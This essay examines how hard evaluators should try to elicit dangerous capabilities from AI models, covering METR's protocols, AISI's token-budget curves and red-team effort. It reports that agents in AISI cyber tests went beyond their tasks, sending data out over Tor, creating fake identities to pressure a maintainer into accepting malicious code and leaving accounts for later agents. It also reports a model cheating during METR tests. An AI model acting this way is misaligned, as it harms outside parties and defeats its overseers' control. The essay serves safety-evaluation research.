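If the standard is taken literally, every inability argument fails. A developer would have to show that no search, however long, could elicit the dangerous capability, but it can report only on searches that have ended. A threshold based on this standard would also put a weak model and a very strong one in the same category, because a model would count as having the capability if it were merely possible to elicit it.

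Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations so that outside experts can review them. If a developer cannot justify them adequately, development should stop, even if no test has shown a dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that a model's autonomous abilities have been fully elicited, so a strict regulator might have to halt the most advanced projects. Anyone who finds that outcome unacceptable will object to the standard, but Barnett and Thiergart would conclude that such models should not be built yet. The two sides disagree largely about how likely autonomous systems are to cause a catastrophe.

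More elicitation would not help if the proxy tasks tested the wrong skills. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model acting alone might find a route to harm that no human would take and that needs none of the tested skills.

Supporters of the finite version can respond by adding a safety margin. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds to allow for techniques that other people keep secret and data evaluators cannot get. For example, a government might have a private database of software vulnerabilities and use it to fine-tune a model better than the developer could. If the threshold is low enough, a model that scores below it would still fall short of the dangerous level after that improvement. But someone has to estimate how large the improvement could be, which depends on whether performance levels off as effort grows and on how much people discover after the evaluation.

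They can also choose a large but finite budget, and thorough testing within it can still distinguish between models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes AISI tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading this as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

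It is harder to decide how large the budget should be. Testers could stop when more effort brings little improvement, but that may happen because they have run out of ideas rather than because the model has reached its limit. If they base the budget on what a government or a large criminal group could spend, they are already using the realistic-effort standard with a very strong actor. The maximum standard differs from it mainly when a model acts autonomously, because then there is no such actor. Even then, the model would have only the computers it had been given or could take over, so testers might base a limit on those.

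### Testing that causes harm

Testers who want to see the most a model can do give it powerful tools, remove its safeguards and set it very hard tasks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that developers use to block cyber misuse.

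On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that agents had taken 19 actions outside their task, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. One agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

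AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. Its investigation found no real-world harm from the incident, although in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented harm.

The permissive conditions were only one cause. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem unsolvable by the intended route. AISI had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time, and it had not told the agents not to deceive people. Better preparation might have prevented much of what went wrong. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so correcting the tasks would not have been enough.

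The maximum standard is only partly to blame. AISI said the test conditions were meant to assess the models' "maximum capability", but it also said that internet access reflected what a capable human attacker would have. A tester following the realistic-effort standard could therefore have allowed internet access too. The maximum standard adds to the danger by giving testers a reason to keep removing restrictions and to repeat the hardest tasks many times.

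During the pause in its riskiest cyber evaluations, the AI Security Institute made three changes, which it announced on 1 October:

- Staff have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and finer network controls limit what agents can reach.
- Monitoring runs during the evaluation and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Evaluation designs assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and staff check that the intended solution works.

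Anthropic made similar changes after Claude models hacked into other organisations' systems during tests. *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* (Dey, Reuters, 31 August) reported that the company had restarted outside cyber testing. Organisations that test models with reduced safeguards must now use isolated systems with no internet access by default, check their security beforehand and watch each test throughout. Anthropic also uses a classifier that can stop a test if the model tries to escape.

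These precautions can make a test less informative. Irregular, which runs such evaluations, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for realism because real attackers use the internet. A model that fails in an isolated network might have succeeded if it could have downloaded the right tool. Testers can copy common tools into the network, but they cannot anticipate everything a model might look for.

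Fine-tuning for the worst case carries a different risk, because it creates a more dangerous model that someone could steal. Testers can reduce that risk by guarding the weights closely and deleting them afterwards. But if they decide some tools or kinds of training are too dangerous to try, they have to widen the safety margin to cover what an attacker might achieve with them.

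## The case for judging by what a realistic human effort can reach

Supporters of the maximum standard still have to say when testers may stop, and a natural limit is the effort a likely attacker would make. Google DeepMind's researchers use this limit in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, where they aim to estimate the score a model could probably reach with an amount of prompting, fine-tuning and inference compute "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Testing only as hard as a casual user who gives up after two refusals would be too little effort, and a search that no attacker could afford would be too much.

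Their reasons for doing elicitation at all also mostly concern attackers, who may steal the model or discover a new technique after its release. Elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to adjust a model so that it fails the tests but keeps the dangerous capability.

The researchers also consider a more cautious rule, under which testers would put in more "quality-weighted" effort than an attacker would, with skilled work counting for more than unskilled work. They think this is "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". They don't elaborate, but specialists who spend six months raising a test score by a few points cannot spend that time securing the model's weights. The researchers leave the right amount of effort open, so a developer who agrees that testers should match an attacker's effort still has to work out how to do that.

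### The cost of breaking in

Security engineers call the effort it takes to defeat a protection its work factor. A safe with the American TL-30 rating has withstood testers with a specified set of tools for 30 minutes of working time. The buyer compares those 30 minutes with the time a burglar would have before a guard arrives.

Encryption is also judged by comparing the effort an attack needs with the effort an attacker can realistically make. Trying every possible 128-bit key would eventually find the right one, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. The maximum standard, taken literally, would count a cipher with a 128-bit key as already broken.

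METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, describes a measure that could serve as a work factor for models. Evaluators fix a target score and find the smallest expenditure that reaches it. The figure is finite only if the model can reach the score at all. METR presents this as a measure of cost-efficiency, but evaluators could set the target at a dangerous level of performance. A model would then be over the threshold for a particular actor if

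C ≤ B

where C is the cost of the cheapest way for that actor to get the dangerous result, including labour, hardware and checking the answers, and B is the most that the actor could and would spend. If C is $300,000, the model is over the threshold for a ransomware gang with $2 million to invest but not for an amateur with $5,000.

A strong argument for the realistic-effort standard is that thresholds exist to trigger safeguards, and safeguards protect people from things that someone might actually do. The DeepMind researchers take a similar view of safeguards, aiming to make dangerous capabilities "difficult or unappealing" for attackers to access rather than impossible.

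The analogy to cryptography is weaker when it comes to measuring cost. Cryptographers have attacked the standard ciphers in public for decades, so they have good reason to think they know roughly what the cheapest attack costs. Evaluators of a new model know only the cheapest route they have found, and somebody else may find a cheaper one. If a team spends $1 million and never gets the dangerous result, it learns only that its own methods don't work at that price, not what the cheapest working method would cost. That cost can also fall after the test as computing gets cheaper and techniques improve.

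### Why the actor matters

A model can bring one person much closer to causing harm than it brings another. Carter Musheno explains this with ladders and gates in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The actor's money, expertise, materials and equipment are the rungs of a ladder towards that gate, and a model may supply some of the missing rungs.

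The evidence from biology is consistent with this. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 people did the laboratory work, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages of it. Newer models might do better. Expert researchers have used fine-tuned models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. It is fair to say that AI "can design a virus" when these researchers use it, but misleading to say so about the non-experts.

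Naming an actor also helps evaluators choose what to test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) gives the example of an attack by software developers who work inside the target organisation. A model's ability to help them write and carry out the attack matters much more than its ability to research the target from outside, because they already know the organisation.

Barnett and Thiergart want the strictest possible elicitation for autonomous systems, but they write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators of misuse need to consider only "capabilities that humans can elicit, not the system's full potential". For misuse, they worry about whether evaluators can find everything that humans could elicit.

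### Two meanings of human-level effort

People who want a test to reflect human-level effort may mean the work that human elicitors would do to prepare the model, such as writing prompts, building a scaffold and fine-tuning. Or they may mean a cap on running costs, so that running the model on a task costs no more than about what a person would be paid to do it.

METR's 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous abilities requires testers to prepare the model well enough that another team could not rapidly and predictably improve its performance. Testers then give the model a token budget worth at least twice the cost of the human labour for each task.

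The two meanings can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a specialist would do a dangerous task for $1,000, and a model can do it with an ordinary scaffold but needs $15,000 of tokens. A moderately skilled group could easily do the preparation, but the model would fail a test that capped its budget at twice the specialist's fee. That failure would be falsely reassuring about a terrorist group, which may be able to find $15,000 but cannot advertise for a virologist at any wage.

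Now suppose instead that a model needs $4 million of expert fine-tuning, after which it does the task for $50. It passes easily under the cap on running costs, yet the preparation is beyond most attackers. For n tasks, the average cost of each is

$4,000,000/n + $50

An attacker who wants to do the task once would pay more than $4 million. After about 4,200 tasks, the model becomes cheaper than the specialist. The preparation might therefore make sense for a criminal business that attacks thousands of companies or a group that sells the finished model.

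METR's staff conceded that success at 20 times the human cost might still be concerning, but gave two reasons for setting their cap at twice the human cost. If an agent costs more than a human, that mostly rules out threats in which it has to compete economically with people, for example by earning enough to pay for its own servers. Agents at the time also generally made poor use of much larger budgets. For a task like building a bioweapon, where one success in many attempts is enough, METR suggested something like ten times the budget, which the agent could spend on parallel attempts, retries or one long attempt.

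How often the cap would change a verdict depends partly on whether the best results are getting more expensive relative to human work. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that METR's headline measurements leave out cost. He estimates that over seven years models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency also improved enormously, but he thinks the cost of peak performance may well have grown exponentially. If that cost grew faster than the length of the tasks, a cap tied to human wages would exclude more and more of what the best models can do.

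Redwood Research found in METR's data that, among tasks models completed, longer ones did not cost more relative to human labour than shorter ones. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of task that models could handle doubled about every three months. On these tasks, at least, a cap on running costs seems to make little difference to the trend. But Redwood's cost ratio is based only on runs that solved the task. If half the runs fail and cost as much as the others, each success costs about twice as much. The ratio also counts only the cost of running the model, so it leaves out any spending on preparation.

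Another measure from METR, the "expenditure horizon", is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder explains that the agent is the better deal only below that budget. A model could therefore be cheaper than a human for a small intrusion but more expensive for a long campaign, so an evaluator who capped running costs would have to say which of the two the threshold covered.

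### METR's method for estimating moderate effort

Matching an attacker's preparation could take testers months. In its 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR suggested that testers instead do some basic work on the model, look at why it still fails, and estimate which failures a moderate amount of further work would remove.

Basic elicitation includes fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. Testers also give it the best scaffold available, with at least a command line, room for step-by-step reasoning and a way to handle tasks too long for its context window. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use whichever performs best.

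Next, they run the model on a development set, which contains tasks they may study and use to make improvements. They keep a separate test set for the final score. Otherwise, they could tailor the scaffold to the test tasks, and the score would be little evidence of how the model performs on other tasks. They sort the failures on the development set into three kinds and treat each differently.

| Kind of failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
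|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: has an easy fix that works on almost any task | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix or patch every one | Fix it and rerun, correct it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: has no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to improve it | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff: has an easy fix that may cause trouble on other tasks | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a general fix, or decide to patch each case | Patch it, or leave it as a failure if testers made a reasonable attempt earlier |

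A bad habit should count as spurious only if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and if it recurs, usually in the same direction. For example, a little training could probably stop a model from always assuming tasks are easier than they are, but a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens it will need has a real weakness.

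Testers can stop working on the development set once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five biggest causes.

Suppose a model attempts 20 test tasks and completes eight. Of its 12 failures, five are spurious, three are tradeoffs and four are real. Its raw score is 40%. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 65%, and successfully patching the tradeoffs raises it to 80%. This lets testers estimate the effect of more elicitation without training the refusals and bad habits out of the model. But the estimate may be too high, because a model that refused at the start might have failed later for a real reason. Rerunning a task after a fix is slower than marking it as passed, but gives better evidence.

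The testers then look for signs that the results are unreliable. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Success on very hard tasks may be luck, and so may scores that vary widely on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the testers tailored their improvements too closely to the development set. If the total falls after they exclude or rerun some attempts, they may be gaming the result. They need specific evidence of memorisation before they exclude a task on which the model did well.

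Finally, the testers write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. The declaration covers only known approaches that would predictably work. METR accepted that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produced large gains within a week. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the result, to test whether such declarations deserve trust.

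The companion protocol allows a small team about a month and a few million dollars for the whole evaluation. If a developer's team cannot bring out much greater ability in a month, METR considers this "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. The team might still have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents might later make such gains much easier.

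METR acknowledged that its staff had drawn the guidelines from experience but had never used them in a full evaluation. They also hadn't confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure were distinct, or that each responded to further work as expected. METR described its resource collection, which included the guidelines, as a "beta" and expected it to contain many mistakes.

Goemans and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a developer could cite its adherence to the guidelines as indirect evidence of adequate elicitation, alongside a full record of the process and an independent review of the transcripts. Adherence shows that the testers looked at their failures, but it is weaker evidence that a determined attacker would do no better, because nobody had tested whether the procedure predicts what an attacker could achieve.

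### What METR does now

METR now bases much of its testing on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation estimates how long each task takes a human, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 2024 protocol also produced a horizon, but from average success rates on tasks grouped by length.

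This work keeps parts of the older method. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, its staff read many failed runs and found that faulty tasks had caused some of the failures. Removing seven problematic tasks raised the estimated horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The staff also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and another simple one, but both seemed to do worse than METR's.

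The token budget no longer follows human wages so closely. METR gave the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget at the time, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. Testers often choose a budget large enough for the score to level off. METR describes this as roughly equivalent to testing at "the highest reasonable level of expenditure", but adds that this level is undefined if the score never levels off.

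Some of the assurance now comes from the developer. In the 2024 guidelines, testers declared what they knew about possible improvements. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. An outside evaluator could not get this knowledge alone, but METR did not independently verify the statement. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a set-up guide for its Codex scaffold, but the model cheated too often for METR to consider any horizon estimate robust.

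METR also considers future progress. It used the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max results to project a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, assuming progress stayed on trend. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of the ability needed for the catastrophic risks it was considering. Those risks came from largely autonomous systems, so the result provides little evidence about how far a particular human attacker could get with the model.

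### A red team in place of the attacker

Human-bounding elicitation uses a red team as a stand-in for the attacker. The team's failure to elicit a dangerous capability is reassuring only if the team has at least as much labour and skill as the attacker.

A team of 100 people working full time for a month puts in about 16,000 hours, while a lone attacker who spends 20 hours a week on the problem for a year puts in about 1,040. But if 10,000 hobbyists each spend two hours looking for jailbreaks, they put in 20,000 hours, and the lone attacker can use whatever they publish.

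A developer that keeps its model on secure servers can repeat the evaluation as new methods appear, and each time the red team can start from the same public knowledge as the attacker. For a model with public weights, the original red team would have to anticipate years of other people's work, or the developer would need a safety margin to account for that work.

Skill is harder to compare than hours. The AI Security Institute distinguishes between an attacker's ability to use elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. A red team of programmers may be far better than a biologist at building scaffolds but still fail to notice that the model has suggested a useful laboratory method. To estimate what a biologist could achieve with the model, the team needs someone who can judge the model's answers.

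Law and ethics can also put the red team at a disadvantage. An attacker may be willing to test a toxin or break into a real company's network and use the results to improve the next attempt, while a responsible red team has to rely on simulations and harmless substitutes. Extra labour may not make up for this, especially in biology, where the real experiment may be the only reliable way to learn which instructions work.

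Human-bounding elicitation deals only with what people could make a model do. Testers need another method for models that might behave differently in use than in a test, for instance because they are sandbagging.

### Attackers whom testers cannot match

States are the hardest attackers to imitate. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a nation state, which has large resources and specialised expertise. Evaluators may not know what they have to match, because much of the relevant information is classified.

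The extra access that developers can give their evaluators is an advantage only while attackers lack it. Barnett and Thiergart report that experts believe determined states could steal the weights of frontier models. After a theft, a state would have much the same access as the evaluators, perhaps with better data and more staff. A developer that relies on having better access than attackers therefore has to show that its security would prevent such a theft.

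A defender of the realistic-effort standard can reply that a state may not need the model. If its own specialists can already do the job for $500,000, it has little reason to spend $5 million getting a model to do it. Barnett and Thiergart agree that sophisticated attackers are less of a concern while models don't significantly exceed human ability. They expect this to change if a model offers something new or makes attacks much cheaper. Even a model below human level might justify a large investment if it let an attacker automate work on a scale no human workforce could manage.

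An attacker's budget depends partly on the ability that evaluators are trying to measure. Suppose a criminal group thinks elicitation has a 20% chance of success. If success would bring in $1 million, the group could reasonably spend up to $200,000 on the attempt. If a more capable model would bring in $50 million, the group could spend up to $10 million, as long as it could raise the money. A test budget based on what criminals spent on earlier tools would then be much too low. Evaluators can avoid this by estimating what the dangerous ability would be worth to an attacker if the model had it, and setting the test budget from that.

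Developers would still be guessing at a criminal group's budget. The table assumes that a developer's best estimate is $100,000 and that it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Specifically, the base-10 logarithm of the budget follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The last column assumes 20 groups whose budgets vary independently.

| Amount spent on testing | Chance that one group would spend more | Chance that at least one of 20 groups would |
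|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | almost 100% |
| $1 million | 16% | 97% |
| $10 million | 2.3% | 37% |
| $100 million | 0.1% | 3% |

The numbers are invented, and real attackers' budgets are not independent. If the developer is mainly unsure how much criminals in general would spend, the true chance lies between the two columns. But matching the typical attacker's spending is too little when one successful attacker can cause a disaster. The DeepMind researchers' objection to outspending the attacker makes most sense if the developer knows who the attacker is and what they can spend. Without that knowledge, spending several times the best estimate may be a reasonable allowance for error.

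Published safety policies give outsiders little help in checking these estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 75% on whether its elicitation matches what potential attackers could do, because its framework ties testers' effort to the resources of the relevant actors. But the framework doesn't specify those resources, and the reviewers also want to know how much compute goes into fine-tuning. Without these figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer tested for a well-funded criminal group or for one person with little money.

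## The case for reporting results at several levels of effort

If a developer publishes an effort curve instead of a single test score, an outsider who doubts the developer's guess about an attacker's budget can look up the result for a budget they find more plausible. McFadyen and colleagues want the curve to cover very large budgets, to indicate what well-funded actors could achieve, and very small ones, to indicate how easily people with little money could misuse the model.

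Most of the evidence comes from AISI and concerns inference compute. Tokens are easy to count, and testers can raise a token budget without new ideas. A curve for skilled labour would be much harder to draw, because an hour of an expert's work is not the same amount of effort as an hour of a beginner's.

### How AISI measured the curves

McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from each of two companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The oldest came out in May 2025 and the newest in March 2026. The models attempted tasks from five benchmarks:

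- TerminalBench, which consists of practical jobs at a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems
- HealthBench, in which the model answers difficult medical queries and a grader applies criteria written by doctors
- Humanity's Last Exam, without its multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by guessing repeatedly

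The researchers added AISI's existing data from 71 capture-the-flag exercises and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. These cyber tests covered a partly different group of models, which brought the total to 12 models.

Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. The researchers combined large token budgets with automatic summaries of the model's earlier work and repeated submissions. A separate model ended a run if at least three submissions in a row gave essentially the same answer. Because the researchers chose simple methods that others could reproduce, they describe their results as a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve.

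To draw a curve, they find the number of tokens, κ, at which each run first reaches its best score, s. The run's score at a budget of t tokens is then

S(t) = 0 if t < κ, and s if t ≥ κ

The curve is the average of S(t) over all runs. A run that solves its task after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 2 million and as a success at any budget of 3 million or more. One long run therefore gives a result for every smaller budget, so measuring the whole curve takes no more tokens than measuring the point at the largest budget.

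METR notes that this shortcut works only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have. Otherwise, results within one long run aren't comparable with results from separate shorter runs. An agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might skip some planning and do better at that budget than the curve shows.

The curve also credits a run with its best answer, even if the model later submitted a worse one. In runs where the model got no feedback, McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last submission lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then moved away from it. An attacker who cannot recognise a good answer would probably do worse than the published curve.

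### Where more tokens help

The table compares typical budgets in published evaluations with the largest budgets that AISI tested. Where the typical budget is a range, the table shows the gain from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in percentage points | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
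| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mainly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two of six, depending on feedback |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Capture-the-flag exercises | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

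The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points without it.

TerminalBench combines a small gain with curves that were still rising, because going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens is a small step. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steep a curve is at its end by looking at the last doubling of the budget:

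g = (score at the largest budget − score at half that budget) / log₁₀(2)

The slope of the curve is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add to the score if the trend continued. A model that gained 3 points over the last doubling has a slope of about 10. The researchers treat a curve as having levelled off if its slope is below 1. On TerminalBench, the gain of 1.3 points between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase, so the small gain doesn't mean that the models had reached their limit. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives about 1 point.

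The gain from a larger token budget depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two software benchmarks by about 25%. That is compatible with the small gains in the table, which start from the top of the range that published evaluations use. An evaluator who used a budget at the bottom of that range would miss much more of a model's capability.

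On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens. At least 99.5% of runs ended because the model was repeating itself, so the models hardly ever used the full budget of 10 million tokens. A flat curve like this can mean that the model has reached its limit, or that the set-up gave it no good way to use more tokens.

### Long tasks and cyberattacks

The case for large budgets is clearest in cybersecurity, where a model can often check its own work by running an exploit and seeing what happens. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular each ran part of their private test collections with far larger budgets than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of the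 tasks.

Older models gained much less from the larger budgets. They tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly cost more without producing more successes. AISI dates the larger gains to models from November 2025 onwards. It cautions that its samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate exact success rates.

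A curve of this shape has steeply diminishing returns. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens adds about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but costs 50 times as much. Individual runs were still cheap for a serious attacker. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and every run cost less than $60.

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with larger budgets, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had solved it before.

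AISI expected performance on these simulated networks to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. In the paper by McFadyen and colleagues, three of the five models were still improving at that budget, but the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had plateaued at a low level and Mythos Preview at a high one.

Agents need such large budgets partly because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested agent needed to complete it, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Tokens rose with human time roughly as a power law, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. At those rates, a task that takes a person twice as long would need between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens.

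AISI also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week of work. An hour is only 60 times as long as a minute, but the token figure rises roughly a thousandfold. That is faster than the exponents imply, so the figures are probably best read as orders of magnitude. AISI described the full analysis as forthcoming. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and nobody has shown that it holds in biology.

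A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers estimates of a model's time horizon. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated 80% horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The longest task in the test collection takes 12 hours, so the upper figure is an extrapolation. The estimated trend in progress among models from the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

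AISI still uses the 2.5 million cap for some comparisons, even though it understates what models can do, because without it the best models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. A low budget can help track progress over time and still be a poor basis for concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

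### Why newer models gain more

A newer model might benefit more from a large budget because it solves harder tasks, solves the same tasks more often or uses fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, so a single lucky success did not count. They then measured how often the model solved those tasks and how many tokens it needed.

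Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. From the oldest to the newest models, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points for capture-the-flag exercises, but by only 3.5 points for SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench.

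Token use fell on four of the six benchmarks. It fell most on the capture-the-flag exercises, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. Part of that difference could be because the models solved different exercises. On the exercises that every model could solve, the newest needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

A test budget that was large enough for last year's models can therefore be too small for this year's. A developer that keeps the budget fixed may conclude that two generations have similar capabilities when the newer one would do much better with more tokens. Averages also hide some declines. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

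### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can use a token budget on one long run or split it among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | Solved with one long run | Solved with ten short runs | Total budget from which ten runs do better (tokens) |
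|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

For HealthBench, "solved" means scoring above the median. Longer runs had barely helped there, but fresh starts raised the result by 28 points. Longer runs help more than fresh starts when the model builds on earlier work, as in writing software. Each run needs enough tokens to make progress, and splitting a small budget ten ways produces ten unfinished attempts. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

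The researchers had two stronger models regrade a sample of answers to check whether the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from wrong answers being marked correct. The original grader had accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

Models also do better when they can submit several answers within one run. The average gain in success rate ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench came within three submissions, while scores on Humanity's Last Exam kept rising for 12 or 13. Feedback mattered most on that exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points if the model was told which answers were wrong and 9 points if it wasn't.

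*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds similar limits on long runs. It measures performance with Elo ratings from head-to-head comparisons, and proves that keeping the best of many independent attempts makes the rating rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Agents improved no faster than this after the first few times their software had to summarise earlier work. On a shape-packing puzzle with a total of 100 million tokens, three medium-length sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. A tester who tried only one way of dividing the tokens could easily have missed the best result.

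### When extra spending is wasted

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured success against dollars spent instead of tokens. They gave security agents offensive tasks from Cybench, a collection of 39 hacking challenges, and defensive tasks in which the agent investigates a recorded attack on a company. Most agents could spend up to $2.10 per task. The researchers then replayed the completed runs to see which would have succeeded within $0.80. The agents didn't know their spending limits, so a lower limit would not have changed how they started.

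On the hacking challenges, the larger limit helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 55.6% to 74.4%, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheaper open model, rose from 76.1% to 86.3%. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, because it had already solved most of the challenges for less than $0.80.

Higher spending did not always bring higher scores on the defensive tasks. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 moved its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9%, while GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% and cost almost twice as much. Kassianik and colleagues explain that an agent that misses the important clue often spends the rest of its budget on searches that don't help. But the defensive scores are hard to interpret because the test is old and public. Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points without access to the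 evidence.

For dangerous-capability thresholds, the refusals in this study may matter more than the spending. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 9.4% of the hacking challenges in one set of runs, when it refused about nine out of ten attempts. It solved 87.2% in later runs, after the researchers' account had passed an OpenAI verification check. The researchers don't attribute the whole change to verification, since other things may have changed between the runs. But someone who saw only the earlier result might have concluded that the model was poor at hacking, and a larger token budget would have done little to correct that.

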